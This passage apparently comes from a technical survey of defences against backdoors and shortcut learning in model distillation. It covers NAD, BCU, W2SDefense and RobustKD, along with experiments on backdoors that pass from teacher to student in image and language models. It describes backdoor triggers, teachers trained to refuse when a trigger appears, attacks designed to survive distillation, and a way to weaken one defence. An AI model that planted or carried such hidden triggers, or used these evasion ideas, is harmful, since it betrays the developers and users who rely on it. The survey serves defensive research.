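Neural attention distillation (NAD) lowered average clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%, about the same loss as fine-tuning alone. With 20% of the training data, NAD reduced attack success to nearly zero.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, point out that the teacher in NAD is only a fine-tuned version of the backdoored model, so it is unclear whether the method can work when fine-tuning has not removed the backdoor.

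The table gives a partial answer, because the model in the fine-tuning column should closely resemble the teacher. With the clean-label attack, the trigger still works about 75% of the time on the teacher but only 9% of the time on the student. This is possible because the student copies the teacher only on clean images, where the teacher's backdoor is inactive. But the two attacks that succeed most often on the teacher also succeed most often on the student. Later tests by another team, described below, include an attack that fine-tuning hardly affects, and NAD still leaves its success rate above 50%.

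Li and colleagues also chose a different value of $\beta$ for each attack. A defender does not know which attack was used and cannot observe the attack success rate, so they could not tune $\beta$ this way in practice.

### Distillation from the suspect model itself

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the suspect model as the teacher. Its method, BCU, runs this model on clean, unlabelled images and trains a student to match its probabilities. Because these images do not contain the trigger, the teacher's predictions show only its normal behaviour.

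The student cannot simply start as a copy of the teacher. Its predictions would already match the teacher's, the loss would be zero, and training would leave the backdoor in place. BCU therefore replaces a random selection of the copied weights with new random values:

$$W_{\text{start}} = (1-m)\odot W_{\text{teacher}} + m\odot W_{\text{random}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that gets a new value and 0 for a weight that stays, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Pang and colleagues replace a larger share of the weights in the deeper layers. They found that resetting only an early layer damaged the model's ability to separate the classes without breaking the link between trigger and label. Resetting the same share in every layer broke the link but also destroyed most of the useful information. Resetting a larger share in the deeper layers broke the link and left the student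 with enough useful information to relearn the task quickly.

In the main experiments, the defender has 5,000 clean images from the same source as the original training data. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning with labels | NAD with labels | BCU without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.9 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
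| Blended-in pattern | 100.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 91.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Clean-label | 99.6 | 97.1 | 52.7 | 1.8 |

The methods differ little on the first three attacks, but deleting part of the network before training gives BCU an advantage on the clean-label attack. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already classify clean images well, so it changes them little. BCU has to rebuild the deleted part using only clean images. Its clean accuracy was 0.6 to 1.3 points below the original model's in these four tests.

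Pang and colleagues also tried images from classes outside the original training data and report that the method still worked against most attacks. This would help a defender who cannot get data from the original source. Unlabelled images can still transfer the backdoor if any contain the trigger, because the student would learn to copy the teacher's backdoored output on those images.

### Making the backdoor show itself

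NAD and BCU use clean images in the hope that the student will forget or fail to relearn the trigger. Ying and Wu (2023) instead try to activate the backdoor during distillation so that the teacher can correct it. Like NAD, their method, Neural Behavior Alignment (*NBA*), uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as the teacher, but it compares teacher and student in three ways: which channels are active together in each layer, how this pattern changes from one layer to the next, and their output probabilities.

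The method also creates substitutes for triggered images by searching for a small change $\delta$ to a clean image $x$ that makes the student's prediction as wrong as possible. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to cause an error is sometimes to make the model favour the attacker's chosen label, so the altered image may activate some of the same features as the real trigger. The student is then trained to respond to $x + \delta$ as the teacher responds to $x$.

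With 5% clean data, Neural Behavior Alignment reduced average attack success across six attacks to 1.52%, compared with 4.68% for NAD and 2.77% for ARGD, an extension of NAD that also compares the relations between attention maps. Clean accuracy averaged 81.14%, practically the same as before the repair. With only 1% clean data, Neural Behavior Alignment did worse than ARGD.

| Loss terms on teacher and student | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
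|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 2.55 | 83.91 |
| Altered images only | 0.53 | 77.24 |
| Both | 1.52 | 81.14 |

The altered images lower attack success but also reduce clean accuracy. Replacing them with real triggered images gave an attack success of 1.38%, only slightly better than with the altered images, so the defender seems to lose little by not knowing the trigger. The case for using all three comparisons is weaker. Attack success is 3.1% to 3.4% with any one comparison, 3.9% to 4.6% with any two, and 2.55% with all three. These differences may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why adding a second comparison should hurt and a third should help.

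The gain over plain fine-tuning is also small in these experiments, because fine-tuning alone already reduced attack success to 7.45%. In the NAD paper, fine-tuning reduced it only to 37.4%, even though both papers use the same network design, the same six kinds of attack and 5% clean data. For the Trojan attack, fine-tuning left attack success at 5.6% in these experiments and 71.8% in the NAD paper. The details of fine-tuning, such as the learning rate and how the images are altered during training, can evidently matter as much as adding distillation.

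### Independent tests of the repair methods

Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments. They used eight attacks, three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates, and gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) performed about as well as plain fine-tuning overall, but its loss of clean accuracy varied more. The large advantage reported in the original NAD paper did not hold across this wider range of conditions.

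Dunnett and colleagues tested NAD under somewhat harder conditions than those in the original tests. They used default settings instead of tuning the method for each attack, and on CIFAR-10 they provided at most 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the training set. But these restrictions are realistic for a defender, and they also applied to plain fine-tuning.

Only two methods clearly reduced attack success more than fine-tuning did, and neither uses distillation. One searches for weights that still work after small changes, and the other trains against artificial image changes that imitate a trigger. Both reduced clean accuracy somewhat more. The benchmark does not include Neural Behavior Alignment. It also omits BCU, because a fair test would have required several sets of outside images and too much computation. BCU's strong result on the clean-label attack therefore rests on the experiments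 in its own paper.

The survey also shows why attack success is not enough to judge a repair. A stop sign with a trigger might no longer come out as "speed limit" but as "give way", which counts as a success for the defence although the answer is still wrong. Recovery accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label, detects this. It varied widely even for the two best methods. Among the methods in the survey, only one had been tested for recovery by its own developers. (Du and colleagues' figures for triggered contradictions and neutral pairs are recovery accuracies.)

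### Removing backdoors from large language models

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many users train only a small number of additional parameters. LoRA, the best-known method, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, which makes it easier for a backdoor to survive.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, combine LoRA with a trusted teacher. Their method, W2SDefense, creates the teacher by downloading a small model such as BERT from an official source and fine-tuning all its weights on clean data for the task. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the teacher is much smaller than the student, which is the poisoned language model, because the teacher only has to be clean.

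The student's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,H(y,p_S) + \beta\,T^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_T^{(T)}\,\|\,p_S^{(T)}\big) + \gamma\,\text{mean}\,\lVert h_S - h_T\rVert_2^2$$

The first part of the loss uses the correct labels. The second uses KL divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, to penalize differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$. The third brings the student's final internal representation $h_S$ closer to the teacher's, $h_T$. BERT's representations have fewer dimensions than a large language model's, so the teacher has an extra layer that converts them to the larger size.

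One set of tests used the rare characters "mn" as the trigger. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success, in that order.

| Defence | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on clean data | 96.1 / 99.8 | 95.7 / 99.8 | 96.1 / 92.9 |
| Translating the input and back | 93.7 / 19.7 | 91.8 / 21.7 | 93.4 / 20.1 |
| ONION | 91.7 / 16.4 | 93.7 / 20.9 | 92.6 / 21.9 |
| Pruning | 94.7 / 51.8 | 95.2 / 14.0 | 94.8 / 99.3 |
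| W2SDefense | 95.8 / 2.2 | 96.4 / 6.3 | 96.3 / 7.0 |

In the first row, which is the control, LoRA with clean labels alone leaves the backdoor almost untouched, so the teacher is responsible for weakening it. This is probably because the poisoned model already classifies clean text correctly, so its loss on the labels is low and ordinary fine-tuning changes it little. Matching the teacher's internal representation forces a larger change, which may break the connection between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label.

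Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory, arguing that distillation increases the information that the student's internal features carry about the correct output. Even if that is true, the features may not have lost information about the trigger, so the measured attack success is better evidence than the theory.

The method also assumes that the defender has enough clean data to train a good BERT classifier. That classifier has no backdoor and takes far less compute to run, so the defender could use it instead. The reason to repair the larger model is its higher accuracy. On SST-2, Liu and colleagues report 91% for BERT trained on clean data and about 96% for undefended Llama-2-7B. If the gap on a task is small, replacing the suspect model is safer than repairing it. Repair is easier to justify for tasks that a small model cannot do, but a small teacher is also less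 useful for those tasks.

### Choosing and testing a defence

The evidence supports trying the following options in order:

1. If the training data are available and the trigger is known, delete the examples that contain it and train a new model from clean starting weights.
2. If the data are available but the trigger is unknown, filter suspicious examples and train with a method such as DPoE. Filtering alone is risky because a few missed examples can be enough to create a backdoor.
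3. If the original data are unavailable, train a replacement from a trusted pre-trained model on clean data, provided that it is accurate enough.
4. If the suspect model is too valuable to replace, distil from a trusted teacher. If there is no such teacher, start with careful fine-tuning and use it as the baseline for NAD or BCU.

This list has no separate entry for LTGR because, although it can reduce a model's dependence on accidental shortcuts, its result on the quotation mark is too weak for security.

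If the trigger is known, the defender should measure the attack success rate before and after each step and compare it with the rate for a model trained on clean data. Even if the attack fails on all 300 independent test inputs in a trial, the true success rate could be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence).

If the trigger is unknown, the defender cannot measure attack success directly. The defender can instead plant a known trigger in a copy of the model, apply the planned repair and test whether the trigger still works. If it does, that is a good reason to reject the repair, but removing one trigger proves little about others. In Pang and colleagues' tests, for example, NAD reduced the success rate of the small-patch attack to 4.7% but left that of the clean-label attack at 52.7%.

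## What a student inherits from a biased or backdoored teacher

Most developers distil a model to get a smaller or cheaper copy, not to repair it. They use ordinary distillation and do not score the examples for shortcuts. The teacher may rely on shortcuts, and if it comes from a public website, it may contain a backdoor. The student can pick up either flaw and can also learn shortcuts that the teacher does not use.

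### How much robustness survives distillation

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether a student keeps the robustness its teacher gained from debiasing. They compared ordinary training with eight debiasing methods. The text methods include several product-of-experts methods and one that separates useful from spurious features inside the model. The image methods include retraining only the last layer and sampling some training images more often than others.

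The models were BERT and T5 for text and ResNet and ViT for images, each in five sizes. BERT ranged from 2 to 24 layers. The text datasets were MNLI and QQP, with HANS and PAWS as their respective out-of-distribution tests. The image datasets were CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the cue is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is the background. For images, out-of-distribution accuracy means accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as water birds in front of a land background.

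For each debiasing method, Cheng and colleagues trained a model of every size without distillation, then used these models as teachers for students of the same size or smaller. They ran each experiment three times. They compared each student with its teacher to measure how much robustness is lost in distillation, and with a model of the same size trained without a teacher to see whether the teacher helped.

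Students were usually less accurate than their teachers, and the drop in accuracy was larger on out-of-distribution data. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were close in size, and a larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. For the smallest student under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with a base-size one raised the reported gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

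In the second comparison, training with a teacher raised in-distribution accuracy but hardly changed out-of-distribution accuracy, which stayed within about one point on the text datasets. A developer who checks only an ordinary test set would see an improvement and could wrongly assume that the model had become more robust.

Cheng and colleagues also tried three remedies. The table shows the average difference between teacher and student, in percentage points. The spurious gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy.

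| Distillation | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| With better training data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| In several steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is hard to interpret. If a student loses 5.1 points on familiar data and 7.3 on unfamiliar data, its spurious gap should grow by 2.2 points, but the published value is 12.7. The published values are close to the sum of the two losses. Even if all three columns were averages of absolute differences, this value could be at most 12.4. The middle column is a safer guide, and it ranks the remedies in the same order.

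Even a correctly calculated spurious gap can be misleading. With better data, the gap is 3.1 points, which looks worse than the 2.2 points from ordinary distillation, although the student is closer to its teacher on both kinds of data.

Better data helped most. For text, Cheng and colleagues used generated examples that another team had filtered to weaken spurious correlations. For images, they used sets with equal numbers of examples from each group. They trained both teacher and student on these data, so a change in the teacher may explain part of the smaller difference.

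Distilling in steps means training a slightly smaller student first, then using it as the teacher for the next size down. This uses the finding that distillation works best between models of similar size, but it requires a training run for every size in between.

Starting the student from the teacher's weights helped least. If the teacher is larger, the student copies its first few layers. But the five sizes of BERT all have different representation widths, so a larger BERT's layers do not fit a smaller one without conversion. The description of the remedy omits this step.

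### Why self-distillation helped in earlier experiments

These results seem to conflict with those of Utama and colleagues, who gained about three points on HANS from plain self-distillation and eight from softened targets. The results probably differ because ordinary distillation copies the teacher's confidence on every example, while the debiasing methods lower it on chosen examples.

A large teacher that confidently labels the bamboo-sticks pair a contradiction may have compared the two sentences, but the student's target contains only the teacher's probabilities. A small student that cannot make the comparison can still match those probabilities by reacting to "not", and few examples in MNLI would penalize it for this. If the target is softened, the student gains much less by reacting to "not".

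Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that students trained with distillation make more confident predictions than models of the same size trained without it. They hypothesize that matching the teacher's outputs adds spurious correlations, but they did not test this by varying the confidence of the targets. Utama and colleagues did vary it, and Du and colleagues showed, by shuffling scores, that it matters which examples a method softens. But in both studies the teacher and student were the same size.

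It is therefore unclear whether softening targets by shortcut degree would also protect a much smaller student. One could test this by distilling a large BERT into a small one three times, once with ordinary targets, once with softened targets, and once with targets softened by shuffled scores. The explanation also doesn't account for the three-point gain from plain self-distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's confidence too. That gain may have a different cause, such as the second round of training.

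### A good teacher with contaminated data

A student can learn a shortcut even from a teacher that ignores it. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) studies subtask distillation, in which a small student learns only part of what a general model can do. The teachers recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the students have to distinguish five kinds of wading bird.

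They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of some or all of the images. In the training data each kind of bird had its own digit, such as 0 for spoonbills and 1 for flamingos, but in the test data the digits were random. The teachers were trained on ordinary ImageNet images and still classified at least 97% of the test birds correctly, so any dependence on the digits must have come from the data used for distillation.

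Chormai and colleagues compared five methods. One trains the student to match only the teacher's output probabilities, while the other four also train it to match the teacher's internal activity at four layers. One of these four, SubDistill, first finds the part of each layer's activity that matters most for the chosen task, then trains the student to reproduce it. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 20%.

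| Teacher → student | Images with a digit | Outputs only | Three other layer methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 90.8 | 91.3–92.3 | 93.6 |
| | 50% | 83.9 | 86.9–91.6 | 91.7 |
| | 100% | 45.6 | 52.0–61.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 0% | 90.0 | 90.5–91.3 | 96.8 |
| | 50% | 62.7 | 63.3–75.1 | 92.7 |
| | 100% | 32.0 | 28.4–30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 91.9 | 93.3–95.7 | 96.4 |
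| | 50% | 72.7 | 73.3–76.8 | 92.1 |
| | 100% | 24.0 | 24.3–28.5 | 58.3 |

When every training image had a digit, all methods except SubDistill fell to between 24% and 32% in the two pairs with different architectures. SubDistill lost up to 38 points but stayed between 58% and 86%.

A student trained only to match five output probabilities can do so using the digit. SubDistill makes this harder because the student must also reproduce the teacher's activity that represents the bird. Two further analyses fit this explanation. In the ResNet18 pair, SubDistill's student grouped images by bird, while the other students tended to group them by digit. When Chormai and colleagues replaced one patch of the image at a time, the student trained on outputs alone depended mainly on the corner with the digit, while SubDistill's student depended on the bird.

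Matching internal activity is evidently not enough in general, since three other methods that do this did little better than matching outputs. One of them compares the same kind of activity maps as Neural Attention Distillation and ended at 24.3% in the last pair. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's advantage to closer alignment with the teacher, but they did not remove its components one at a time to see which matter.

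The comparison has other limits. The same three researchers helped develop SubDistill. They tuned the layer-matching strength for every method on a validation set in which the digits were random, and building such a set requires knowing the cue. A pasted digit is also easier to recognize than most natural shortcuts.

Close alignment helps here because the teacher does not use the digits. If the teacher relied on a shortcut or contained a backdoor, a student that copied its internal activity more closely might also copy the flaw.

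### Giving more weight to the counterexamples

Another approach keeps the teacher's probabilities but changes how much each example counts. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, add a small classifier that tries to predict the label from one of the student's early layers. If simple cues dominate these layers, the small classifier should be confidently wrong on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. The method then multiplies the teacher-matching loss for the example by

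$$w = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the early prediction is correct}\\[2pt] e^{\beta m^{\alpha}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two highest probabilities and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. Suppose the early classifier gives the loading-dock pair 0.80 for contradiction, 0.15 for entailment and 0.05 for neutral. Then $m = 0.65$, and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$ the weight is about 13. The bamboo pair keeps a weight of 1 if the early prediction is correct. LTGR weakens the signal from shortcut examples, whereas this method strengthens the signal from counterexamples.

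Errors alone don't reliably identify counterexamples. On Waterbirds, early layers misclassified nearly all of the counterexamples after one epoch, but Tiwari and colleagues found that only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified examples were counterexamples. They use confidence to distinguish errors on counterexamples from other errors, and they retrain the early classifier after every epoch so that the weights follow the student's progress.

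The teachers were larger models already debiased with Group DRO, which optimizes accuracy on the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. DeTT, an earlier method, reuses the teacher's last layer and gives extra weight to examples that another model got wrong. CivilComments is a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are the cue.

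| Dataset | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | DeTT | Early readouts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8 | 84.9 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 44.1 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| MNLI | 14.1 | 51.0 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a debiased teacher. On the first three datasets, early readouts add four to five points to ordinary distillation but only 0.1 to 3.3 to DeTT.

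The MNLI row is less reliable. The DistilBERT student trained without a teacher had an average accuracy of only 50.7% on MNLI in these experiments, while Du and colleagues report 82.37% for the same model. Tiwari and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the large gain over such a weak baseline is little evidence that the method works.

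Ordinary distillation in the table uses only the teacher's probabilities. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the true labels half the weight, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Du and colleagues, by contrast, had found that LTGR needs the true labels. The difference makes sense because Tiwari's teacher, unlike LTGR's, is debiased, and a student of a debiased teacher relearns the shortcut from the labels.

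Training the student doesn't need group labels, but training the teacher with Group DRO does, and Tiwari and colleagues also used them to choose the settings. The method therefore helps shrink a robust model, but that model must be trained first.

### Shortcuts in distilled reasoning

Developers often distil language models through text instead of probabilities. Many proprietary models do not provide their probabilities, and even when they do, matching them is difficult because different models split text into different units. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, the developer keeps the texts with correct answers, and the student learns to write similar texts.

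Keeping only correct answers does not remove shortcuts. A teacher could choose "contradiction" for the bamboo pair because of the word "not" and then write a plausible comparison of the two sentences as its rationale. The answer is correct, so the rationale stays in the training data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes this argument formally for worked examples that a model generates for itself. A rationale that led to the answer and one written afterwards to justify it can fit the observed question and answer equally well. Telling them apart requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

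The student may also skip the reasoning and learn to link features of the question directly to the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) addresses this problem and reviews earlier remedies, such as splitting training into two stages or adding questions with changed details and answers.

*Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled language models generalize worse than their teachers. For example, a distilled model may solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fail on the reverse problem, 3 + 2 = 5. This matches the results of Cheng and colleagues, although failing to generalize does not prove that a model used a shortcut.

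In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026), models that imitated expert solutions did best on the training problems but got worse on the test benchmarks. The paper attributes this to shortcuts in the solutions, which are written to teach readers and may skip steps a model needs. Its method, which uses a contrastive objective to discourage such patterns, did worse in training but better on unfamiliar problems.

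Students carry the teacher's way of reasoning over to new questions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) fed each distilled model's answers back into that model, its teacher and the student before distillation to see which models assigned each step a high probability. It found that some steps on unseen questions came from the teacher. Developers want this transfer, but a teacher's undesirable behaviors could presumably spread in the same way.

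Softened targets do not apply directly when the student trains on finished texts, because these contain no probabilities to soften. A developer could give suspicious texts less weight or leave them out, but would first need a shortcut score that works on reasoning.

### When a backdoor reaches the student

If the teacher has a backdoor and the distillation data are clean, the student never sees the trigger. It may still learn the backdoor, depending on the kind of trigger and on what it copies from the teacher.

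According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor passes through clean data only if its trigger occurs naturally in that data. Distillation erases artificial triggers because they don't appear in the examples on which the student copies the teacher. This fits the results for BCU in the previous section, where distilling a suspect image model on clean images largely removed most attacks.

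Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tested whether three backdoor attacks on image models survive distillation that copies the teacher's internal features. After distillation, one attack succeeded on 6% to 24% of triggered images. The other two, which their developers designed to survive transfer to another model, succeeded on 50% to 96%, so distillation is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it.

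For language models, the difference between distilling from text and distilling from probabilities is large. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled these teachers into students of the same size or smaller, using either ordinary questions or requests to continue number sequences. None of the students saw a backdoor example. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests they refused, across four students and four triggers.

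| What the student learned from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| The teacher's number sequences | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| The teacher's written answers | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| The teacher's probabilities on number sequences | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| The teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions | 31.0 | 85.5 |

Students trained on the teacher's text inherited essentially none of the backdoor. A backdoored teacher answers clean questions normally, so its text contains no sign of the trigger. Its probabilities also cover all the words it did not choose, and these can contain traces of the hidden behaviour. Smaller students inherited less: with the trigger that transferred best, Gemma's refusal rate was 85.5% for the student of the teacher's size and 56.5% for the smaller one. Mansurov and colleagues ran most experiments only once, so the individual values are uncertain, but the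 contrast between text and probabilities appears in both model families.

This matters for confidence regularization and LTGR, described in earlier sections, because both need the teacher's probabilities. They should therefore use a teacher whose origin the developer knows.

Training a student on the teacher's text avoids passing on a backdoor only if the prompts contain no triggers. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied distillation data that contained triggered prompts, and trained reference students to separate the teacher's influence from that of the data. For Llama and Gemma, when the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the reference students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students, so the teacher added little. For Qwen, which had the smallest student, the teacher was essential and influenced the student mostly through its text.

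In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher rates them word by word. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) found that this can also pass a backdoor to the student, as long as the teacher's preferences differ consistently between inputs with and without the trigger.

Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that manipulated images in the distillation data can give a student a strong backdoor even when its teacher has none. Developers therefore need to check the origin of both the teacher and the data.

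The student's starting weights also affect what it inherits. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) warns that a student designed purely for accuracy can fully inherit a poisoned model's internal representations. A student with random starting weights avoids this, and it can be prepared with a little clean data before distillation. Cheng and colleagues' third remedy, starting from the teacher's weights, is therefore unsuitable when the teacher's origin is unknown.

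### Cleaning the teacher's features during distillation

Chen and colleagues propose a defence for developers who want to compress a suspect image model. It relies on their observation that the internal features of backdoored models vary more than those of clean models, by at least 30% in their experiments. Their method, RobustKD, adds a correction to the teacher's features $F$ at each layer that the student copies:

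$$F' = F + m\,p$$

The correction $p$ has the same size as the features, and $m$ sets its strength. Training adjusts the correction to reduce the variance of $F'$ while the teacher still classifies clean images correctly. The student then learns from the corrected features. Neural Attention Distillation, by contrast, repairs a model without making it smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested the two surviving attacks on four image datasets with several teacher-student pairs. Average attack success across the 12 main combinations of dataset and models fell from 85% to 7% for one attack and from 71% to 5% for the other. The highest remaining success rate was 10.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 0.7 to 6.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary feature distillation.

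The defence was weaker when teacher and student had similar architectures, with the attack succeeding up to 13.3% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can partly get around it by keeping the variance of the features low. This modified attack succeeded 12.9% to 19.4% of the time, still well below the 90.6% success rate on the teacher.

A more serious problem is that the published procedure uses attack success to choose the strength of the correction, much as the original tests of Neural Attention Distillation used it to choose a setting. Chen and colleagues found the method fairly insensitive to correction strength, so a fixed value might work, but the reported results probably overstate what a real defender would achieve. The method also works only when the student copies internal features, and its developers leave extending it to output probabilities for future work.

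### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait that affects everything a model writes can spread to a student more easily than a backdoor, even through data unrelated to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, known as subliminal learning. For example, if a developer instructs a teacher to love cats and has it continue sequences of numbers, a student trained on those sequences may also prefer cats. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can also occur between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

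Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge can transfer in a similar way. They trained a teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science test, and distilled it into a small Qwen model using only number sequences. The student scored 56.3% on the test questions, compared with 50.0% before distillation and 47.4% for a student distilled from a teacher without that training. On GPQA, a harder science test, the corresponding gap between the two students was only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

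Subliminal learning is not fully reliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work that found the effect brittle, and its own results vary considerably for individual traits. It also finds that related traits tend to transfer together, so a test for one exact trait could miss a related one. Developers cannot rule out such a transfer by reading the distillation data or searching it for suspicious words.

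### Testing the student

A robust teacher does not guarantee a robust student, so the developer has to test the student separately. For shortcuts, the most useful comparison is between the student, the teacher, and a model of the student's size trained without distillation, all given the same in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. It also helps to measure how often student and teacher agree on unfamiliar data, because Cheng and colleagues found that they often agree on familiar examples but diverge on unfamiliar ones.

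A developer who suspects a particular cue can test whether the student depends on it by changing only that cue. Chormai and colleagues did this by replacing the digit in the corner with a different one. For text, the developer could remove a negation where doing so doesn't change the correct answer, or rewrite the hypothesis with fewer words from the premise. The developer should also run the test on the teacher. If only the student's answer changes, the shortcut probably comes from the distillation data or the student's limited size.

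*Inherited or Learned?* has a good design for studying a known trigger, testing teacher and student on the same 120 instructions with the exact trigger, with six other strings of the same length, and with no trigger. The six control strings matter because a student may have learned a broader rule than its teacher, such as refusing whenever a prompt ends in an unusual way.

The test should also recognize the backdoor behaviour when the student words it differently. Mansurov and colleagues first counted a refusal only if it contained the exact sentence that the teacher had learned, and every student scored 0% because the students refused in their own words. They then used a language model to judge the answers by meaning and measured refusal rates of up to 85.5%. The model agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

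To find out where a student's unwanted behaviour comes from, the developer needs a control student, trained in the same way but on text from an unmodified model of the same family as the suspect teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses such a control. If both students show the behaviour, the suspect teacher is probably not the cause. If only the suspect teacher's student shows it, the developer should replace the teacher and distil again from clean starting weights.
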